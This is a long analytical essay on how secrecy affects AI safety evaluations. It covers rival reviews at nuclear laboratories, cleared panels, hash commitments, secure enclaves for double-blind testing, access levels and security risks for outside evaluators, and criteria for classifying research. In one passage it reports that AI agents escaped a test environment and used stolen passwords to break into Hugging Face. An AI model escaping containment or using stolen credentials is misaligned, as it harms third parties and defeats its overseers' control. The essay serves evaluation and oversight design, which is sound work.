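Rivals are useful reviewers only while their approaches differ. Staff move between Los Alamos and Livermore, and the Energy Department has encouraged the two laboratories to share codes, which worries some observers. The National Academies judged the laboratories' peer review healthy on the whole but recommended that they keep using separate approaches. AI evaluators also risk becoming too alike. If a company and a government institute put the same questions to a model with the same software, they will probably agree even when both are wrong.

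The clearest documented case of closed review catching an error comes from Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads and has no full American rival. Its staff made a mathematical mistake about a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a warhead, and in-house reviews missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found the mistake, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both Los Alamos and Livermore adopted it.

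These examples come from the laboratories, which tend to remember their successes, and nobody outside can count the mistakes that closed review has missed. In both cases, though, the useful reviewer didn't share the team's habits, and a review board of the evaluators' close colleagues would have lacked such a person.

### Errors that lasted

Soviet engineers knew about a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl reactor more than two years before it exploded. Inserting the control rods, which should slow the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the Chornobyl NPP's own account, engineers measured and documented this in December 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The authorities didn't inform all the operators of the design's weaknesses or change the procedures to allow for this one. In April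 1986 the effect helped trigger the explosion of Unit 4. In its review of the disaster, the IAEA (1992), the UN's nuclear agency, pointed to a lack of feedback from operating experience.

Secrecy was only one cause. The authorities also had plans to upgrade such reactors but carried them out slowly or not at all. Still, the testers had found the problem, and their finding didn't reach the people who needed it. A classified AI test could fail in the same way if it revealed a dangerous ability and the uncleared engineers who run the model never heard about it.

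From 1973 the US government spent more than 20 years funding studies of "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe distant places by psychic means. Most of the work was secret, and none of the reports went through scientific peer review until the last year or so of the program. In the mid-1990s the American Institutes for Research brought in outside experts, including the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman, for *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program*. One evaluator illustrated eight standards of good method with an experiment that appeared to meet them all.

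Once the evaluation was public, a psychologist who was thinking of repeating that experiment looked at the procedure more closely and found several ways in which information about the targets might have leaked. The official evaluation had not settled whether any leak occurred, and this remains uncertain because the original team had trouble reconstructing details it had never written down. Secret AI evaluations can at least avoid this lack of records by keeping full transcripts and notes for a later auditor.

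### Cleared outside panels

A government can also give security clearances to independent scientists and ask them to review its secret work. The best-known American group, JASON, has advised the government for more than six decades, and many of its studies are classified. It has about 70 members, according to a notice on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* lists the NNSA, the CIA and the Census Bureau among the agencies it has served.

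JASON's members can read the secret data and question the people who produced it, which allows a real audit. Most are academics whose careers don't depend on the agency they are reviewing, but the group depends on agencies for money. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled its contract and refused to explain the decision. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) describes how the NNSA kept the group running with a short contract. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep consulting JASON, but the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON abides* reports that the department later requested no funding for it, so the House added $3 million. The group has survived, and an order for its administrative support, worth up to $7.0 million according to HigherGov (2026), runs until the end of February 2027.

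The public may learn very little from such a review. JASON's study of ageing plutonium for the NNSA was classified, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. Even the Department of Agriculture refused a freedom of information request for a JASON report it had sponsored. A panel like this can tell officials that an AI evaluation is unsound, but it needs their permission to warn anyone else.

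Legislators can get around part of this problem by choosing the reviewer themselves. In the 1980s, six members of Congress asked the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to let Ray Kidder, a physicist there, study whether the United States needed nuclear tests to keep its warheads reliable. According to a laboratory report, the director agreed to give Kidder the necessary material and had a senior manager prepare a separate report. Kidder and the manager reached different conclusions, so Congress heard from a qualified dissenter as well as from management.

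### Tests by two governments

Two governments can test the same model together, as the American and British institutes did in 2024, or separately. A joint test involves more experts, but separate tests are a better check because a mistake in one needn't affect the other. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second team borrows the first team's questions and prompts, the chance that both miss it could stay close to 20%.

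Few pairs of governments trust each other enough to compare secret results in detail. Britain and the United States do so on nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement, which allowed a British reviewer to examine Sandia's work. Even independent tests by two governments will both be wrong if the developer gives them a weaker version than the one it later sells.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

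A team can prove that it did not alter a secret test after seeing the results. It runs the file of questions through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even a comma produces a different one. The team publishes the string before it tests the model. Afterwards, it shows the questions to a reviewer with security clearance, who repeats the calculation and checks whether the strings match.

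Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two requirements: the published string must reveal nothing about the file, and nobody should be able to pass off a different file as the original. A plain hash can reveal a short question, because somebody who guesses it can hash the guess and compare the result with the published string. The team prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

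A fingerprint can also show that two models were given the same test. But *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) points out that a result on a benchmark nobody else has seen is uninformative on its own, because the questions might be trivial. *TRUCE* (2024) therefore proposes a separate commitment to each question, so that an auditor can check the quality of a few without seeing the rest.

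If the owner of private data chooses which parts an auditor sees, it can choose the good ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method that uses a public source of random numbers to select the sample after the owner has committed to a fixed dataset. If an auditor inspects 100 questions from a 1,000-question test, the chance of finding at least one bad question is more than 99% when 50 of the 1,000 are bad, 65% when 10 are bad and 10% when only one is. The sample could go to a cleared reviewer rather than to the public, and outsiders could still confirm that the owner hadn't chosen it.

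The owner can cheat by committing to the same questions several times and showing only the most favorable draw. With 10 bad questions, making five attempts instead of one raises the owner's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues counter this by fixing a name for the test in advance and having independent servers refuse a second commitment under that name. Their method can't detect questions that the owner never committed to, so a company could leave out the one subject in which its model was dangerous and still pass every cryptographic check.

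Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, suggested publishing the test itself, with readable questions and hashed answers. Anyone could then score a model by hashing its replies, without seeing the answer key. This would let outsiders repeat the test, but it works only for answers that have one exact wording and are hard to guess. Bricman describes a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one processor core, but an attacker with a list of 10,000 chemical names could still try them all in a week, or sooner by asking a model to put the most likely names first. The readable questions would also be an attention hazard.

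### Unclassified twins

Another option is to write a public test that resembles the secret one in format, difficulty and marking but uses harmless facts. Outsiders can examine the public test, and any faults they find in its marking or prompts will probably affect the secret version too. Cleared staff then give both tests to the same models and report how closely the scores agree. The WMDP benchmark paper reports a similar comparison using the 122 biology questions withheld from release.

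Scores on the public and secret tests may diverge over time. A developer can train its model on the public questions, which raises its public score without changing its secret one. In nuclear physics, the tests may be poorly matched from the start because the secret test covers what textbooks omit. Agreement on last year's models is therefore weak evidence of agreement on this year's, so cleared staff have to repeat the comparison. Readers have to trust the staff's result, though a single figure for the agreement is easier to release than the questions.

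### What secrecy does to later research

All these substitutes help find errors, but they don't help researchers who would have built on a study if they could have read it. The best measurement of that loss comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. The subjects included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

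When the programme ended, the government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders at once, on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years and one filed in June 1945 for only a few months. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and open patents would be misleading. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, therefore compared each secret patent with open ones from the same field and year, and tested whether the difference between them depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

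Longer secrecy seems to have reduced later use of wartime patents by inventors who had no contract with the government's research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years later, and it then faded. Gross takes this to mean that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the ideas permanently.

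Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies with a high share of secret patents in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without a government contract. Yet the orders apparently kept the inventions secret, as officials wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945, as the orders ended.

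The study has several limits. American patents did not list citations until 1947, so Gross can't see the earliest follow-on work. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so they show that two inventions are related but not that one inventor had read about the other. Companies may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The study also doesn't establish whether the country as a whole invented less, because the fields with the most secrecy were growing fast both before and after the war.

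The effect probably runs in the same direction in AI evaluation, because evaluators also build on one another's methods, but the 15% figure doesn't carry over. The wartime damage came partly from lost income, since a secrecy order delayed the inventor's patent and could keep the product off the market. A company that withholds an evaluation can still sell its model. However, a delay of three or four years is far more serious in a field that moves as fast as AI.

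Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to wartime research contractors' inventions, possibly because contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it, especially military suppliers. If the same holds for AI, secrecy may do little harm to laboratories and agencies that can exchange secret methods, and most of the harm will fall on researchers outside that group.

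## How outside researchers can take part

Companies and agencies could limit the harm that secrecy does to later research by admitting more outsiders to the work. But most independent AI researchers have no security clearance, and non-citizens generally can't get one.

### What outsiders contribute and what they need

Outside evaluators have no product to release and no attachment to the company's own tests, so they can find blind spots that the company's staff share, as the British reviewer did at Sandia. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that independent testing makes it harder for a company to report only its best runs. Government testers are also independent of the company, but they may be unable to publish what they find.

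Evaluators need access to the model before its release, preferably to a version without safeguards. They also need information about the model, such as any hidden instructions it was given. A model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it was instructed not to reply, and an evaluator who can read the instructions is more likely to know which. Companies often share little of this information. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings.

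Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, evaluators need the freedom to publish. If a company can veto their report, they can still help it fix the model, but the public has little reason to take their silence as a sign that the model is safe.

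### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Question it and read its reasoning, with safeguards on or off | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data; see how likely it was to choose each word | See and change its internal calculations |
| Information | Hidden instructions, dual-use topics in the training data, performance of safety filters | How the company ran its own tests | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data |
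| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep asking. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals (0.99^100). With AL2 access, the evaluator can look up the probability the model assigns to the opening words of a compliant answer, and may spot the problem after one request.

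The levels measure how much an evaluator can learn about a model, not how much harm a dishonest evaluator could do. Even AL1 includes a helpful-only model, one without safeguards, which someone could use immediately to plan an attack. Much of the additional risk at AL3 is to the company's secrets, because evaluators who can see the internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. A company might sensibly give a researcher deep access to an ordinary model but no access to a helpful-only one.

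Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3 methods on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that the evaluators who receive model weights are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. The European code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so the three levels are one interpretation of that requirement. The levels don't cover the freedom to publish, which an evaluator would have to negotiate separately.

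### Supervised rooms and vetted sharing

A company can let outsiders read sensitive documents in a supervised room on its premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including escorts, background checks, temporary accounts and a ban on connecting outside devices to the company's wireless network. This arrangement suits an auditor who needs to read transcripts or check marking rules but doesn't need to take a copy away. It is less suitable for a long series of experiments, especially if the evaluator lives in another country.

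A company that chooses to keep material secret can let outside researchers read it in a supervised room, because the company decides whom to admit. An agency can't let a visitor without a clearance read classified test questions, even under supervision. But it can invite the visitor to check unclassified parts of the test, such as the software, the statistical plan or a set of similar but harmless questions.

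Test owners can also share their questions with vetted researchers, as SecureBio does with its virology test. Several teams can then run the same test without making it public. Vetting reduces the risk of misuse, but each new recipient could leak the questions.

Outside evaluators find it particularly hard to keep their test questions secret from the company being tested. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the company's servers, the company can normally read them. It may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing arrangements do especially little to protect evaluators' secrets. If the company gives the evaluator the model's weights instead, it puts its own secrets at risk.

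### Testing a model that neither side can see

A secure enclave, used in confidential computing, is a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read. It is meant to protect both sides. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side can check before sending anything, much as an auditor can use a hash to check that nobody has altered a secret test.

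In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the process:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and the institute put test data on another. Each also supplied a fake version with the same format and none of the secrets.
2. A researcher used the fake versions to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on how the real model and data could be used.
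3. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. They could also check that the enclave was running the software they expected.
4. The two servers sent the real model and data to the enclave through encrypted connections.
5. The enclave ran the test and sent the results only to the researcher who had started it. It then deleted what remained and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run. A real evaluation would probably take much longer to approve, because this one used stand-ins for secret material. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the data were five rows from a public set of biology questions.

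A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the model's answers.

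The evaluators had to trust Google more than that description suggests. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. Trask and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to work on them. Until they close these gaps, the pilot protects strongly against accidental leaks but less strongly against a company determined to cheat.

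Hiding an evaluator's questions from the company also prevents the company from noticing if the evaluator is asking for help with a real weapon. The company therefore has to vet the evaluator more carefully beforehand or limit what leaves the enclave.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to be useful for cybersecurity tests and to government bodies. An agency could test a company's model without receiving the weights or showing the company its questions. But it would still need approval to put classified questions on the machine, and only cleared staff could read the answers. Enclaves therefore help governments mainly by winning companies' cooperation, and do little for researchers without clearances. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and hopes the work will inform voluntary standards.

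### RUSI's study of the risks

Companies often cite security as a reason to limit outsiders' access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, examined the security risks of such access through three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI companies.

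Their matrix compares different kinds of access, from asking the model questions to working with the computers that run it, against risks such as theft and accidental exposure. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
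|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

Changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, since someone could remove safeguards or add a hidden weakness that affects later users. Asking the model questions is among the least risky, despite its "high" rating for bypassing safeguards. Once a model is on sale, any customer can try to bypass its safeguards, so an evaluator with the same access adds almost nothing to that risk.

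The ratings are expert judgments rather than measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Few of the incidents they cite involved outside evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak shows that vetting alone can fail when recipients get a copy they can pass on, but it is much weaker evidence about evaluators who use a model on the company's servers.

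Hurel and colleagues propose that companies and evaluators adopt common terms for access, such as the three ALs, and agree on how to grant, monitor and end access. They also want both sides to share information about security incidents and use it to revise the matrix. Many of the precautions they recommend are ordinary, such as security training and accounts that expire automatically, and companies could adopt these without waiting for better enclaves.

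Google supported the study, and AI companies took part in the workshops. Their involvement doesn't make the risks less real, but the matrix covers only the risks of granting access. A full comparison would also include the risk that a company releases a harmful model because outsiders couldn't test it properly.

### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators' working conditions in 2026 fell well short of these proposals. In July some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they got days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Several groups often shared one connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't finish large tests in time.

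A cap on the number of test runs weakens the evidence. If an evaluator runs a test 300 times and the model never does anything dangerous, the true rate of dangerous behaviour is probably below about 1%. If the cap allows only 30 runs and the model again does nothing dangerous, the evaluator can't rule out a rate of nearly 10%.

Money is another obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where Russia and North Korea also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and EquiStamp would have to keep them secret.

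Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies admit evaluators voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. An evaluator who criticises a company too harshly may not get access to its next model. Evaluators could therefore soften their published findings even if the company never asks for a change.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should test models during training instead of just before release, because a model can do harm inside the company before it is released. An incident that month supported his argument: OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen passwords to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Earlier testing would give evaluators more time, but companies would have to trust them with unfinished models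 for longer.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI's staff had to decide what to share with METR. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

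OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publicly specify what the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

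Korbak said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes Korbak as METR's technical contact for the investigation. They write that they followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak freely. They also write that Balesni, who worked with other companies on ways to monitor AI, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

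According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers also fear that OpenAI may retreat from a recent safety commitment, but the company denies this.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies and the messages to METR, which are presumably confidential. The accounts may be partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but sent something that OpenAI considered off limits, and OpenAI's confidentiality concern could have been genuine even if its abrupt action frightened other employees.

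The dispute didn't stop METR's investigation, which had already produced its report, but it could hinder later ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint someone to coordinate with evaluators, and that person has to make many small decisions about what to share. If the rules are unclear and they could lose their job over a wrong decision, they will probably share less. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what the evaluators may see and who can approve exceptions.

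### What happened when pathogen research became harder to enter

Nobody has measured how much AI safety research is lost because outsiders can't take part. The best comparison comes from biology. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could possess dangerous pathogens. The scientists Casadevall and Relman warned that such policies might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable, according to *Pathogen Security*.

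In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for that effect in papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They found that after 2002 more papers appeared each year, more scientists wrote them, and more newcomers joined the field. Collaboration between organisations also increased, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access.

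But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding as before. Authors also joined and left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that Dias and colleagues used for comparison.

The effect on international work was mixed. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that didn't require live, dangerous bacteria. The rules applied mainly to people who possessed such bacteria, so they don't directly explain that decline. Researchers may have become wary of the whole subject, or the foreign groups may have had other reasons to leave.

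Another possible explanation for the higher cost per paper is that government spending on biodefence rose sharply at the same time. If funding had grown from $10 million to $60 million while the number of papers doubled from 100 to 200, the cost per paper would have tripled from $100,000 to $300,000, even without any effect from the new rules. Much of the new money could have gone into laboratories, vaccines and drugs, which lead to papers only after years, if at all. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the two explanations, because research on it wasn't subject to the new rules and presumably received little of the new money.

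*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes stricter rules that agencies added themselves, which could also have caused some of the extra cost. The funding boom may equally have hidden some of the damage, since the field might have grown even faster under looser rules.

The pathogen rules limited who could handle dangerous material but left scientists free to publish most of their results, so they resemble restrictions on access to a model more than they resemble classification. If the comparison holds, access rules could be doing harm even while the number of outside evaluations grows, because funders could be paying much more for each one.

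## Deciding which work needs a classified setting

Classified settings have the strictest access rules, so using one needs a stronger justification than keeping work private.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for moving a piece of AI safety research into a classified setting runs as follows:

1. Researchers can't answer the question without hazardous information.
2. Releasing that information would help attackers more than defenders.
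3. A classified setting would keep it secret better than the alternatives.
4. Somebody would still catch the researchers' errors.
5. The gain in security would exceed the loss of outside talent and public accountability.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. If the premises are independent, someone who is 80% sure of each should be about 33% sure of all five (0.8^5). The premises may also hold for only one part of a project, such as an answer key.

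### Stand-ins and rediscovery

Researchers can often replace hazardous information with something harmless, as the WMDP team and the laboratory trials did. But checking that a substitute works requires using the hazardous version at least once. For facts that textbooks omit, such as warhead dimensions, there may be no public question similar enough to use instead. The need for hazardous information therefore better justifies a small classified project to calibrate public tests than running every test in secret.

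Even if releasing a discovery would favour attackers, secrecy achieves little when they soon make the same discovery. The Defense Science Board (1970), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, made this point in a report by a task force that included Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force wrote that truly important discoveries had never stayed secret, and that American and Soviet precautions had not long delayed Britain or China in building hydrogen bombs. Secrecy could also slow the country that imposed it. America's lead in computers and microwave electronics grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research.

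The same advisers still wanted to protect detailed drawings, special manufacturing techniques and the weaknesses of systems in use. A country that knows a bomb is possible still has to build one, and a blueprint saves it years. In AI research, finding that models can help with a certain kind of attack is like knowing that a bomb is possible, while a working prompt or an answer key is like the blueprint. Secrecy is more likely to protect the prompt or answer key than the general finding.

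### How well classified systems keep secrets

The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. This was an estimate by experienced people rather than a measurement, and some secrets last much longer. For example, IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years.

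Vetting does not remove the danger from insiders. Congress set up the Moynihan Commission to study government secrecy, and its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) concluded that the main threat came from people who already held clearances and decided to spy later in their careers. Loyal officials also leaked almost routinely to win policy arguments.

The FBI arrested a contractor with a Top Secret clearance on 23 October 2026. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), prosecutors allege that he repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to his work and gave information to a journalist. No court has ruled on the charge. If the allegations are true, the background check and the need-to-know rule both failed.

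Leaks are a biased sample, though, because the public rarely hears about the secrets agencies manage to keep. The Moynihan Commission cited Allied codebreaking in the Second World War and Lockheed's secret aircraft projects as successes, and noted that most newer wartime examples were still classified. Classified settings should also be compared with the alternatives. A company can't run a government background check, and its computers are usually connected to the internet.

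These advantages are greatest against hackers, and smaller against an employee who has already passed the checks. They also shrink as more people get access, since each person who knows a secret adds to the risk of disclosure. A classified question set that 20 testers use on one isolated machine is probably safer than it would be at a company. If thousands of cleared officials can open it on a shared network, it is much less clear which setting is safer.

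### Mistakes inside the wall

The Defense Science Board's advisers thought classifying technical information could do more harm than good by stifling criticism. They reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people. One member predicted that within ten years American weapons research would be little better than mediocre.

The weapons laboratories' rival reviews show that closed work can still get serious criticism, but somebody has to organise and pay for it. A second team helps most if it doesn't simply repeat the first team's test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods to test whether a developer's safety conclusions still hold. A secret project can get the same benefit if a second cleared team designs its own test. A sponsor can therefore arrange error-checking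 before the work starts, and has no basis for the fourth premise without doing so.

### The evidence on overclassification

Officials who decide what to classify may be poor judges of whether secrecy does more good than harm. The Moynihan Commission found that they considered only the possible damage to national security, and it wanted them to also weigh the benefits of disclosure and the cost of protection. Agencies took an estimated 3.6 million new classification actions in 1995 and held more than 1.5 billion pages of secret records over 25 years old. In the commission's report, Moynihan quoted Senator John Kerry, who had seen thousands of documents about missing soldiers and thought that no more than a couple of hundred pages should still be secret.

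Congress did not pass the classification law that the commission wanted. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that works to get records released, had testified to the commission. In *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today* (2016), he told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. The 2009 executive order did include one of them, a rule against classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

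Recent inspections suggest that many officials still apply the system carelessly. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents inspectors read. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure doesn't mean a third of the documents should have been public. The flaws inspectors found in classification guides are more worrying for AI research, because most people who mark documents follow a guide. Eight of the nine guides they examined had some deficiency, and three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment.

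Appeals test more directly whether secrecy was still necessary. In the same year, an interagency panel ruled on 33 documents that agencies had refused to declassify in full. It released 20 completely and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies on the other 7. But people appeal when they think an agency was wrong to withhold a document, so these 33 may not be typical. They also included records about Laos in 1961 and Iraq in 1991, and some may well have deserved secrecy when they were new.

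The panel is also slow. It decided 14 appeals that year and closed another 44 for procedural reasons or because the requester withdrew. It received 34 new ones, so its backlog of about 1,200 fell by 24. At that rate it would need 50 years to clear the backlog. Even a favourable ruling may not be final. The National Security Archive describes a document that the panel declassified in 2009 but that Defense Department reviewers blacked out almost entirely several years later.

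A defender of secrecy can reply that old diplomatic and military records are a poor guide to weapons research. An official who classifies an answer key can describe exactly how it would help someone build a weapon, but it is hard to imagine how a 60-year-old memo about Laos could cause harm. Some critics of the classification system accept this distinction. The National Security Archive's *Systematic Overclassification of Defense Information Poses Challenge for President Obama's Secrecy Review* (2009) supports "high walls" around nuclear weapons design data.

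Given the record of overclassification, a "Secret" stamp is weak evidence that anyone weighed the losses from secrecy, though that record doesn't settle whether any particular AI test should be open. The Defense Science Board recommended requiring a written justification and a time limit for each decision to classify, and an agency could easily adopt both for AI evaluations.

### Six questions in order

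The premises can be turned into questions that a research team or agency asks before it starts:

1. **Does the work need hazardous information that no harmless stand-in can replace?** If not, do it openly.
2. **Does the law already require that information to be secret?** If so, use a classified setting for it and go to question 5.
3. **Would release help attackers more than defenders, and for how long?** If not, publish.
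4. **Would voluntary secrecy protect it well enough?** If so, keep it private and share it with vetted people.
5. **Can independent experts check the work inside the classified setting?** If not, arrange that first.
6. **Does the gain exceed the loss of talent and accountability?** If so, classify the smallest part that needs it. If not, redesign that part or drop it.

Asking the questions in this order saves effort because a project that stops at one of the first four never has to wait for a clearance or a secure room. Answering "no" to question 4 doesn't by itself let the government classify privately funded work.

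### Six cases

| Case | Question that settles it | Likely setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design question set | 2 | Classified |
| Virology benchmark | 4 | Private questions, public scores |
| Realistic test of weight theft | 4 | Confidential until the company fixes the weaknesses |
| Threshold of a government cyber benchmark | 6 | Classified tasks, public description of the threshold |
| Study of deception in models | 1 | Open report, guarded models |
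| Ordinary interpretability research | 1 | Open |

The correct answers to nuclear weapon design questions are Restricted Data, so nobody can legally choose a more open setting for testing a model on them. People can still disagree about whether a developer needs this test. Someone who thinks getting plutonium is the main obstacle to building a weapon might be satisfied with unclassified questions about open physics and a check that the model refuses dangerous requests. Someone who expects models to work out secrets from public science would want cleared experts to grade the answers.

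A **virology benchmark** doesn't need a classified setting. Most of the people who can write good questions have no clearance, and they can take part under SecureBio's arrangement, which keeps the questions private and the scores public. The benchmark would need to be classified if its questions drew on an old weapons programme or on intelligence about a foreign one. A cautious reviewer might also want to classify a set of questions about making viruses spread more easily, arguing that vetted sharing is too weak a safeguard against a pandemic risk. The government could do so if it commissioned the set, but it would lose the help of many of the best virologists.

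**A test of weight theft.** A report on the test would help thieves until the company fixed the weaknesses. The Defense Science Board recommended restricting such information, but warned that the restriction must not stop people from recognising and repairing the problem. This warning strongly favours company confidentiality over classification, because most of the engineers who do the repairs are uncleared. Somebody who worries mainly about foreign intelligence services might still choose a classified setting, because they would consider a test realistic only if it used an intelligence agency's own methods, which are classified.

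**The cyber threshold.** There is good reason to classify the benchmark's tasks, but a general description of the threshold would reveal much less. People can disagree about how detailed that description should be, depending on whether they worry more that developers would aim just under a published threshold or that developers can't contest a standard they have never seen. There is no public evidence about which problem is more likely.

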